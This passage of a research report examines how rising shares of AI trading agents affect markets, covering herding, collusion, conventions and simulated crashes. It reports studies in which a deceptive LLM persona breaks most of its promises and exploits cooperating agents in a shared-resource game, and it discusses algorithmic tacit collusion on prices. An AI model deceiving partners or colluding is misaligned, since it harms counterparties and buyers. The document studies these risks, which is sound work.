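Correlated choices also make the game more volatile. Chong and colleagues measure volatility by how much the gap between the two sides varies from round to round, on a scale where independent coin flips score 1. If the sides were "buy" and "sell", this gap would be the order imbalance that moves a price. Volatility was 1.00 with no Pro agents, 0.89 with one, 1.60 with six and 2.59 with 11. The herding calculation predicts a minimum near the critical share, where the two groups' leans offset each other. A calm market could therefore be close to the point where the stronger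 model stops having an advantage.

If acting alike is the problem, agents could in principle solve it by sometimes choosing at random. How often they need to do so depends on how many others run the same model. In the example with *e* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.8, they would have to choose at random in at least 22% of rounds at a share of 30%, 67% at a share of 50%, and 96% at a share of 90%. Any fixed rate of random choice only moves the threshold to a higher share.

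The pilot tested a loose version of this remedy by giving every agent a private random number each round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. Pro agents did not regain their edge at any of these shares, and the lone Pro agent lost its edge. Few choices seem to have depended on the number. Pro's choices matched the obvious rule of picking A when the number is below one half in 58% of calls, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

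People may be better than copies of one language model at avoiding the same choice. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment by Ballestero and others in which 16 language models each played two-player games with a copy of themselves. When the game rewarded different choices, the copies made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. If that difference holds in markets, replacing people with copies of one model would make crowding worse even if the model were just as good as people at picking opportunities.

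### Which personas survive

Sellers who keep prices high face the opposite problem. They do best when none of them undercuts the others, but each is tempted to. The repeated prisoner's dilemma reduces this to a choice between cooperating and defecting. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Google's Gemma 3 model play this game with different instructions. Neutral agents were told to maximize their payoff, benevolent agents to avoid exploiting their partner, and deceptive agents to mislead their partner for gain. Each pairing played 15 games of 30 rounds with messages and 15 without. Every choice had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, so an agent could not be sure whether its partner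 had meant to defect.

The researchers then treated the average payoffs as those of a population game and applied replicator dynamics. They repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the games to test how much the result depended on chance. Without messages, a population of neutral agents could resist newcomers in 86% of the resamples, and a population of deceptive agents could do so in 26%. These figures add up to 112%, so both populations were stable in at least 12% of the resamples, with an invasion barrier between them. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and benevolent agents formed the stable population in 70% of the resamples.

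Messages helped honest agents recover from accidents. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them.

The study prints one payoff matrix, whose pattern matches the games with messages.

| Average payoff per round | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
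|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The benevolent persona earns the most against every opponent, so with these payoffs it could spread from a single agent without first reaching a minimum share. Its lead over the neutral persona is as small as 0.01, which helps explain why it did not win in every resample. All the payoffs are far below the 3 that steady cooperation would earn.

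In a pricing game, the cooperators would be the sellers who keep prices high, so whatever protects them harms buyers. But if rival sellers' agents promised each other to keep prices high, authorities might have evidence of an agreement, which they lack when collusion is tacit.

A second game in the same study gave the opposite result. Four agents shared a supply of apples, and in each round they chose to harvest or to clean up the pollution that would otherwise destroy the supply. When agents could send messages, a lone deceiver earned 7.13 a round, while the three benevolent agents earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.76 and the others earned 2.14 each. The deceiver promised to clean and then harvested, and the others could not stop cleaning without ruining the supply for themselves. In groups without a deceiver, agents earned about 2.2, so an agent would gain by becoming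 the first deceiver.

A market with several sellers resembles the apple game because a seller can punish an undercutter only by lowering its own price, which also hurts the sellers who showed restraint. The two-player results may therefore be a poor guide to larger markets. They also come from one fairly small model, and payoffs this close together could change if the personas were worded differently.

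### Overturning a convention

The experiments that come closest to tipping in the strict sense concern conventions, where players gain by choosing the same option and do not care which one it is. Driving on the left or the right is the usual example.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a committed minority of confederates who always used a different name.

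In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it. The largest minority that failed to spread the new name was 21%. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

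The formula for the invasion barrier gives one half here, because both names earn the same reward. A smaller minority can succeed because it never switches names and because people judge from a limited number of recent meetings. Suppose each person remembers the last 12 partners and uses the name that most of them used. If confederates make up 15% of the group, they will be a majority of those partners about once in 1,500 cases. At 25%, this happens about once in 70 cases. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch. In the researchers' own model, the threshold is about 24% in large populations with a memory of 12 meetings, and lower with shorter memories. The researchers warn that 25% is not a universal value.

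*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model, or 48 for Llama 3. Agents chose between the letters Q and M, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and saw only their last few meetings. Populations that started without a convention settled on M more often than on Q, so the paper calls M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

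| Model | Committed share needed to overturn M | Committed share needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |

The critical share ranged from zero to two thirds in the same game. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. These are rough values for a single pair of letters, from ten runs per condition (three for Llama 3), but the small samples can't explain differences this large.

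Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the preference for M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third meeting, agents chose M 56% of the time because they responded differently to equivalent histories of Q and M, and all 40 populations eventually settled on M.

One critique argued that data leakage could explain such findings equally well, since the models may have read about naming games during training. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues point to biases that appeared only at the group level and to minorities that overturned conventions. The original study also found group-level biases when random strings replaced the letters. For markets, it may not matter much whether a behavior comes from training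 text, as long as it also occurs in situations the text did not describe.

Conventions also persisted in populations without committed agents, except when Llama 3.1 populations had agreed on the letter Q. A minority that had overturned a convention could therefore probably leave without undoing the change. By contrast, Xu's simulated prices fell back when the second seller stopped using its learning algorithm.

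### Would a quarter be enough in a market?

The 25% figure does not apply to collusion, because a seller whose rivals have raised their prices can earn more by staying slightly below them than by matching them. In the naming game, by contrast, a person whose partners have switched loses money by holding out. A committed minority that charged a high price would mostly lose customers to the other sellers, unless it also punished those who undercut it.

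Commitment can also reduce an agent's earnings, but this doesn't affect the experiments because confederates keep to their choice whatever they earn. Under Ashery and colleagues' payoffs, an agent that matches its partner in a quarter of meetings loses 12.5 points per meeting on average, while one that matches in three quarters gains 62.5. A firm would accept such losses only if it expected to profit from the new convention. Commitment would be even worse in the minority game, where rivals could win simply by choosing the other side.

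Some features of markets resemble conventions. Traders benefit from using the exchange where others already trade. Sellers who want to raise prices together need to do it at the same time, and those who use "resetting" software might settle on the same night of the week. A committed minority could plausibly establish such a practice, which might then make collusion easier. The minority's critical size would depend on the models, how much history they use and the practice it had to replace.

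### Language models that trust their own information

Following other traders can be sensible because their trades may reveal what they know. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models follow others more than people do. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, replacing its 32 London finance professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

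Participants trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each sees all earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before learning the signal, they decide what they would do with a good one and with a bad one. Someone who would make the same trade in both cases is ignoring the signal. Hansen and Lee call this herding only if the trade also follows the majority of earlier trades.

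In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so it always pays to follow the signal. In the other, the market maker thinks there is probably no news and adjusts the price slowly, so following the crowd can be profitable. The percentages below come from Hansen and Lee's 2026 presentation of the study.

| Share of decisions | People, price adjusts fully | Models, price adjusts fully | People, price adjusts slowly | Models, price adjusts slowly |
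|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on good signal, sell on bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Same trade, following the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The models never herded in either version, partly because they reasoned badly. In one case, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if there had been no earlier trades. Given those trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was profitable after either signal. When the price adjusted slowly, herding would have been the better choice in more than a third of the models' decisions.

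When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15. Firms therefore have a reason to tune their agents to herd when it is profitable, and the low rate of herding may disappear once they do.

Other evidence is mixed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, contrast the Federal Reserve result with *Fin-Bias*, a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that language-model traders have strong behavioral tendencies that together produce familiar market phenomena, and *Machine Spirits* (2026) finds that different models behave very differently in the same asset market. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model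 Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether herding increases under market stress. Hansen and Lee did not mix people and models in one market, so their results do not show how herding changes with the AI share of participants.

The experiment's definition of herding also excludes traders who take the same side because they reason alike from the same information. Each agent in the experiment had its own signal. Two agents who always follow independent signals of 70% accuracy take the same side 58% of the time, but they would agree every time if both read the same news story and interpreted it alike. Agents that trust their information and ignore the crowd could therefore still all sell at once.

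They could also all make the same mistake at once. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad news. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news, Claude 3.5 always bought on bad news and sold on good news, although the instructions explained the colors. Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Suppose 60% of the agents in a market ran Claude 3.5, the rest followed their signals correctly, and good and bad signals were equally common. Then 60% of the buying would come from agents that had received bad news.

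## Simulated stock markets with a rising AI share

A mistake that many agents share, such as Claude 3.5's reversed colors, does little harm if other traders have the money to take the other side. Hansen and Lee could not test this because their agents traded one at a time. Three simulations from 2026 put many AI traders in one market, let their combined orders move the price, and vary the number of AI traders. In two, the effects grow gradually with the AI share, while in the third, crashes go from rare to certain when the number of agents triples. Much of the difference comes from the researchers' assumptions about the other traders and about price impact (how far a given volume of buying or selling moves the price).

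### A risk that more agents do not dilute

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues split each agent's order into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the share's true value and its price. The remainder reflects other influences, such as a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, and an agent typically buys 1.5 shares per dollar of gap. If it orders 36 shares, the corrective part is 30 and the remainder is 6.

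Unrelated remainders cancel out in a large market, because some agents buy too much and others too little. Remainders that agents have in common do not cancel. If each agent's remainder has variance *v*, and the average correlation between two agents' remainders is *r*, the variance of the average remainder among *N* agents is:

(1 − *r*) × *v* / *N* + *r* × *v*

The part divided by *N* shrinks as more agents join, but *r* × *v* stays the same. Ross and colleagues call *r* × *v* the risk floor.

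To estimate it, they gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. By the formula, the variance would be 0.0114 for the average of eight agents and still 0.0100 for the average of a thousand. If the remainders were independent, averaging eight agents would reduce the variance to 0.0026.

More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. General ability scores and whether both models came from the same company together accounted for 48% to 58% of the variation between pairs, though sharing a company made no detectable difference. The evidence is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because the pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs. The researchers also averaged five answers per situation before comparing models, which removes some of the randomness that would make individual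 agents in a market differ.

The formula describes a market in which every trader is an AI agent. If AI agents are only a share *s* of traders, and everyone else's errors are independent, the floor becomes *s*² × *r* × *v*. The floor is 4% of its all-AI value when 20% of traders are AI agents, and 25% when half are. The typical size of the shared error is the square root of the floor, so it grows in proportion to the AI share and has no threshold.

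### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues then had language models trade a single stock for 100 rounds. Its true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the rounds and drops to $90 after two thirds. Each agent sees recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy signal of the true value. The other participants are noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and a market maker, who quotes prices. The price moves in proportion to net orders per trader. All the language-model traders in a run use the same model.

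As the AI share of traders rises from 0% to 100%, the average gap between price and true value falls steadily. With only AI traders, the gap is $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet has the highest general ability scores of the three but trades the most cautiously, so it corrects prices the least.

In another version, every agent received eight comments per round, all claiming that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower estimate. An agent that accepts this treats a stock worth $120 as if it were worth about $92 to $96, and sells at $100. The experiment varied the AI share of traders from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the pricing error rose steeply as that share increased. With only AI traders, the error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed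 the price toward the true value, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's. When the comments were harmless and contradictory, all of the three models' orders did.

Agreement among agents therefore helps correct prices faster or makes them less accurate, depending on what the agents read. The study reports no critical share, but it tested only six widely spaced shares, with three runs each, so it could easily have missed one. Volatility rose with the AI share under both kinds of commentary, so prices can be more accurate on average and still more volatile.

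Using noise traders as the non-AI participants affects both results. Any informed trader would improve on people who trade at random, so the falling error does not mean that AI agents would price shares better than the human investors they replace. Under false commentary, nobody recognizes that the shares are underpriced, because noise traders ignore value and at an AI share of 100% only AI agents remain. A few investors who disbelieved the commentary and had money to spend could profit from the error and shrink it.

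### A formula for the critical share

Agents may also sell because the price has fallen, and then each sale can set off the next. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli derives a critical AI share for this loop, where AI share is the fraction of the market's capital that AI agents manage for clients.

The loop starts with rules that limit losses. Suppose a client has €100, all of it in shares, and never wants to have less than €50. A common type of rule is to hold shares worth a fixed multiple of the money above that floor. If the multiple is two, the client can hold 2 × (100 − 50) = €100 in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the client has €90, and the rule now allows only 2 × (90 − 50) = €80 in shares, so the agent sells €10 worth.

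The formula needs five quantities:

- ***a*** is the AI share of capital.
- ***p*** is the fraction of AI-managed capital that follows such a rule at the same time.
- ***e*** is the strength of the rule's reaction, meaning the fraction of wealth sold divided by the fractional fall in price. In the example it is 10% / 10% = 1.
- ***D*** is the market's depth, or how much trading it can absorb.
- ***L*** is the price-impact coefficient. Selling a fraction *Q* of the market lowers the price by *L* × *Q* / *D*.

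If the price falls by *x*, the agents sell a fraction *a* × *p* × *e* × *x* of the market. Their sales lower the price again, by *x* multiplied by *a* × *p* × *e* × *L* / *D*. This multiplier is the loop gain, which works like the one for adoption at the start of the report. Below 1, each further fall is smaller than the last. The gain reaches 1 at the critical share:

*a*\* = *D* / (*p* × *e* × *L*)

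The gain at any other share is *a* / *a*\*, so all the falls together add up to the initial one times:

1 / (1 − *a* / *a*\*)

Suppose half of AI-managed capital follows the rule, *e* is 1, and selling 1% of the market lowers the price by 5%, so that *L* / *D* is 5. The critical share is then 1 / (0.5 × 1 × 5), or 40% of capital. At an AI share of 20%, an initial fall of 2% makes the agents sell 0.2% of the market, which lowers the price by another 1%. Their next sales lower it by 0.5%, and so on, with the total fall approaching 4%.

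| AI share of capital | Multiplier | Total fall after an initial 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 2 | 4% |
| 32% | 5 | 10% |
| 38% | 20 | 40% |

When the AI share reaches 40%, every round of selling causes an equally large further fall, so in the formula the decline never stops. The total fall grows fastest just before that point. Raising the share from 8% to 20% adds 1.5 percentage points to the total fall, while raising it from 32% to 38% adds 30. A regulator who extrapolated from the early years would badly underestimate the later falls.

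The formula depends on how much capital follows the rule, and in this example the critical amount is 20% of the market. If only a quarter of AI-managed capital followed the rule, the critical AI share would be 80%. People or simple programs following the same rule would have the same effect, as portfolio insurers did in 1987.

### Why the calibrated market has no jump

Kohli also simulates a full market with 20 large American stocks, whose underlying returns he draws from real data for 1990 to 2022. The agents are programs, not language models, but the correlation between their opinions matches measurements of real language models, including the risk floor that Ross and colleagues estimated. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% cut their holdings in half when a client has lost more than 15% from the peak. Kohli measures the five-day market fall that the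 agents' trading causes in the worst 1% of periods.

This tail loss is 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when agents manage 1% of the market's capital, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. The first percentage point of AI share adds 62 basis points, each further point up to 5% adds about 20, and each point from there to 15% adds about 7.5, so the curve flattens rather than tips. The change is also hard to see in ordinary statistics, since annual volatility is 19.5% without agents and 19.7% at a share of 15%.

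The curve flattens because Kohli assumes that price impact grows with the square root of the amount traded, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. As a sell-off grows, each additional sale moves the price less, so the loop gain falls and the cascade dies out.

Records of real trading support this assumption for large orders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found that a square-root curve fits price impact over 178 days of trading in Apple shares much better than a straight line does. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a study of the Tokyo market, describes impact as proportional to order size for small orders and nearly proportional to its square root for large ones.

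These studies look at a single investor who splits up a large order, though, and their results may not apply to thousands of agents selling together. Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, try to reconcile the square-root law for single large orders with the finding that average price changes are locally proportional to the market's overall imbalance between buying and selling. Kohli applies the square root to the agents' combined orders. If proportional impact is the better description, his main results understate the effect of all the agents selling.

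Kohli also tests this case, with proportional impact and selling rules for every agent. Tail losses then rise from 308 to 1,052 basis points as the AI share of capital goes from 5% to 20%. This effect is much larger, but still slightly less than proportional to the share. Kohli concludes that the critical-share mechanism exists and that flattening impact limits it.

His own estimate of the loop gain, which reaches only 0.06 at a share of 20%, suggests another reason. If the gain grows in proportion to the share, as in the formula, it would reach 1 at an impossible share of 333%. On an average day, then, the agents in this market react too weakly to cause a runaway fall at any share. The simulation also halts agent-driven declines once the market has fallen 7% in a day, which makes an abrupt collapse less likely.

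A market could tip at a constant AI share if liquidity falls, so a critical share estimated from average days may not hold in a panic. In one test at an AI share of 5%, Kohli made other investors retreat in turbulent periods, so that the same orders moved the price up to twice as far. The market remained stable, but when he raised the limit to three times as far, the agents' effect on prices grew without bound in one of three simulated markets. In the worked example, cutting the market's depth to a third would lower the critical share from 40% to 13%.

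### Selling rules and model providers

Using more kinds of AI, a natural remedy for agents with similar opinions, has no measurable effect on market-wide losses in Kohli's market. Replacing a dominant provider that serves about 80% of agents with ten equal ones changes the tail loss by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%. This is because opinions mostly move money between stocks. An agent that rates one company highly buys its shares and sells others, so shared opinions crowd agents into the same few stocks without pushing down the whole market. A selling rule, by contrast, reduces all of a client's holdings at once.

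Changing the rules works much better. Giving agents different thresholds and risk settings lowers the tail loss by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days lowers it by 24%. Combining both changes with a cap on the agents' daily trading lowers it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Adding random noise to each agent's opinions raises the tail loss by up to 12% and costs clients as much as 2.3% a year. Random choice helps in the minority game because players lose by being on the same side, but here it mostly produces pointless trades.

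The speed of the service also affects tail losses. Kohli compares the agents with a traditional automated adviser that uses the same opinions but reviews each client once a month, on staggered dates. The agents, which check risk daily and trade immediately, cause 1.5 to 1.9 times the adviser's tail loss at the same share of capital.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends using different models or setting hard limits on total order flow, because adding traders that use the same model does not diversify the risk. This conflicts with Kohli's result less than it seems to, because using several providers does help when only one fails. When Kohli fed false pessimism to a single provider's agents for five days, the market fell by 105 basis points if that provider served 80% of agents, 67 if it served 40%, and 19 if it served 10%. When the false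 signal reached every provider, the market fell by more than 120 basis points regardless of the number of providers.

*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that agents with different forecasts in calm times may still process market data in similar ways, and so come to agree under stress. If this is right, Kohli's fixed correlations understate how alike the agents' opinions become in a crisis.

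A record of real trading supports the emphasis on settings. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two groups of language-model agents that traded cryptocurrency products. In the smaller group, which traded mostly with play money at live prices, a risk slider set by the user strongly predicted how much the agents borrowed. The agents also saw a list of the three assets with the largest gains, and they picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. A display that every agent sees can therefore steer many of them to the same asset.

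In the larger group, 3,505 accounts traded real money for 21 days, all using the same model. On one occasion, 45% of the active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. That threshold is low, because the group made about 300,000 transactions, or roughly 100 every ten minutes. About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling. Agents on one model can evidently rush into the same purchase, but most of the time some bought while others sold. Nobody varied the AI share, so the data can't show how it would affect this behavior.

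### Replaying the crash of 2020

To see what the agents might do in a real crisis, Kohli replayed the daily returns of the 20 stocks in seven past downturns and added the agents' trading. The table gives the largest fall from peak to trough and how much the agents deepened it.

| Downturn | Fall without agents | Added at an AI share of 5% (of capital) | Added at an AI share of 10% (of capital) |
|---|---|---|---|
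| 2020 | 39.7% | 6.1 points | 8.6 points |
| 1998 | 25.3% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000–01 | 26.3% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2018 | 23.2% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The agents do the most damage in fast crashes. In 2020, an AI share of 10% deepens the fall from about 40% to about 48%. In the slow declines of 2008 and 2022, the agents sell early and buy back before prices reach the bottom, so the low point is no deeper. The effects for 2018 and 2022 are too small to distinguish from zero. Doubling the AI share raises the damage in 2020 by about 40%, again less than proportionally. With the changes to the selling rules and the trading cap, the extra fall in 2020 shrinks to about 2.5 points, although the margin of error is just as large.

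These figures do not show what would have happened if AI agents had managed a tenth of the market in 2020. The historical prices already reflect panic selling by people and by funds with similar rules. Kohli adds the agents' sales to that selling, whereas real agents would have replaced some of those investors. If they had replaced the ones who panicked, the extra fall would have been smaller.

### How many agents make a crash

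Kohli's simulation moves one day at a time, so it cannot show a crash that lasts minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulates one hour of trading second by second, with up to 800 agents. Each agent holds 300 shares worth $100 apiece and makes a decision every four minutes, about the time a popular trading system took to reach one in the paper's tests.

The agents follow the measured behavior of three language models. After a false, unsourced report of bad news about the company, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold everything. Without news, Luna did not trade, DeepSeek usually sold after a large price fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall.

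The other participants are value traders, who know that the share is worth $100. They buy 80 shares per second for every dollar that the price falls below this. Price impact is proportional to net selling, but up to five times as strong when the market is volatile.

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall to at least 5% below the true value within the hour. After the false report, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, 150 agents in 30%, 200 agents in 92%, and 300 agents in every run. The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

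The set-up explains the threshold. If 200 agents each sell 300 shares over four minutes, they sell 250 shares per second. Value traders buy that many when the price is about $3 below value, so steady selling would cause a fall of only 3%. But each agent sells its whole holding in one order, which moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one, so a few orders close together can push the fall past 5%. With price impact held constant, or each sale split into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes. Even with these changes, the market crashed in every run with 400 agents, because steady selling at that pace is enough to cause a fall of about 6%.

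The jump from 2% to 100% partly reflects the definition, which counts a fall of 5.1% but not one of 4.9%. When agents worsen a crash that began elsewhere, its average depth rises more evenly as agents are added. A sell-off as large as that of 2010 lowers the price by 9.2% on its own. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepens the fall to 13.8%, 400 to 17.3% and 800 to 23.7%. In the runs with a false report, the price also recovers within minutes, so the change does not meet the persistence condition for tipping. The agents' clients still suffer a lasting loss, which averages 5.2% of their holdings with 400 agents.

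A price fall can set off a crash without any false news, but the number of agents it takes depends heavily on the model. The researchers added a smaller sell-off that lowers the price by 2.6% on its own. It became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. Gemini agents had a similar effect only in larger numbers, with crashes in 58% of runs with 600 agents and 92% with 800. Luna agents made no difference at any number. The Gemini figures are unreliable because they are based on only a handful of answers per situation. When the researchers resampled those answers, the crash rate with 800 agents ranged from 0% to 100%.

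Mixing the three models equally does not help against the false report, because all three sell on it, and 200 agents still crash the market in 92% of runs. Mixing does help when the price falls for another reason, because Luna stays out. Varying when agents trade makes a larger difference. When each agent trades on its own schedule, at intervals between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crash the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still crash it in 97%.

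These agent counts do not translate into an AI share because the simulated market has no fixed number of shares or investors. The threshold rises in proportion to the market's depth, as in Kohli's formula. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the American broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. A very small AI share of all investors could therefore crash one thinly traded stock if the agents all held it and followed the same model.

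### Limits that stop the selling

Wang and Saxena tested three limits with 400 agents. An order freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually fast price fall. A loss limit caps each agent's holding and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A source check prevents agents from acting on news until a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

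| | False report | Small sell-off | Large sell-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without limits | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The source check works only against false news, and it is less reliable if a second outlet copies the first. The loss limit acts too late to prevent some crashes after a false report, because the agents sell before they have lost anything. The freeze works in all three cases. It does not depend on what the language model reads or concludes, so it would also stop agents that run different models.

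A loss limit must stop the agent from trading rather than make it sell. When the researchers replaced the limit with orders to sell automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more accounts past their 3% thresholds. This is the runaway loop in Kohli's formula, and the feedback gain in this market was large enough to cause it.

The trading pause that American exchanges already use would not have helped after the false report. It starts when a stock's price stays too far from its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' sales were spread over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and no pause started in 300 runs.

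Ordinary trading can also trigger the freeze. In a calm hour, it interrupted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. The freeze looks especially effective in this simulation because the value traders never panic or run out of money, so they bring the price back while the agents wait.

The limits also help when bad news is true. When the share's value fell by 8%, 400 agents without limits pushed the price roughly 10% to 11% below the new value. Their clients ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. In Ross and colleagues' market, accurate information brought prices closer to value without such limits. Their agents compared the price with a signal of the share's value, so they had a reason to stop selling when it became cheap.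 Wang and Saxena's agents responded to the news by selling everything, whatever the price.

### Who is on the other side

| | Ross and colleagues | Kohli | Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | AI share of traders | AI share of capital | Number of agents |
| Other participants | Traders who act at random | No individual traders, only a formula for how prices respond | Traders who know the true value and always buy below it |
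| Price impact | Proportional to net orders | Flattens with size, rises with volatility | Proportional, up to five times stronger when volatile |
| Effect of more AI | Smaller errors with sound information, larger ones with false commentary | Tail losses rise at a slowing rate | Crashes go from rare to certain |

No trader in these markets behaves like a human investor. Random traders cannot exploit the agents' mistakes, so they make false commentary look especially harmful. Value traders with unlimited money make recovery look easy. Kohli's formula includes other investors only through the prices at which they absorb the agents' orders, so it leaves out people who anticipate the agents' sales and sell first. *Dissecting AI Trading* studies markets made up entirely of language models and names markets with both human and AI traders as an open question.

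Adding human investors to Kohli's formula shows roughly how much their trading could change the critical AI share, which was 40% of capital in the worked example. Suppose that for every 1% fall in price, human investors buy shares worth 0.1% of their capital, on top of the ordinary response that price impact already reflects. The critical share then rises to 50%. If they sell the same amount instead, it drops to 25%. The AI agents are identical in both cases, so a critical share measured while people are buying as prices fall could be twice as high as the one that applies when they sell.

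## Records of prices after firms adopted algorithms

In the simulated stock markets, the critical share depended on what researchers assumed about human investors. Records of real prices don't require such assumptions because real people compete with the software. But researchers using these records cannot choose the AI share, and often cannot tell which firms use an algorithm. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations, large online shops and American apartment buildings.

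### Finding the petrol stations that adopted

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority as it happens. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these reports to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. Vendors say the software learns from past sales, rivals' prices and market conditions, and that most stations let it run without human intervention. If that is accurate, the software counts toward the share of AI participants.

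Stations do not disclose their software, so the researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same title. The researchers tracked four measures for each station: the number of price changes per day, the speed of its response to competitors, and the sensitivity of its prices to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they identified the week of the sharpest change, or break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

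Stations also choose whether to adopt, which can mislead researchers. An ambitious new manager might buy the software and raise margins in other ways too. The study therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, meaning something that makes adoption more likely but affects margins only through adoption. If headquarters subsidizes the software for the whole brand, a station may adopt for reasons unrelated to its own manager or town. The instrument fails if headquarters changed its pricing policy at the same time.

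As a check, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used local broadband quality as the instrument, since most of the software runs online. The estimated effects in that draft of the study were in the same direction but somewhat larger. In the previous year's draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), they were about five times as large. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

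### A step when the last station adopts

Margins rose only at stations that had competitors, which makes some explanations other than coordination less likely. If the software had only improved forecasts, or if adopting brands had only become better managed, margins at stations without competitors should have risen too.

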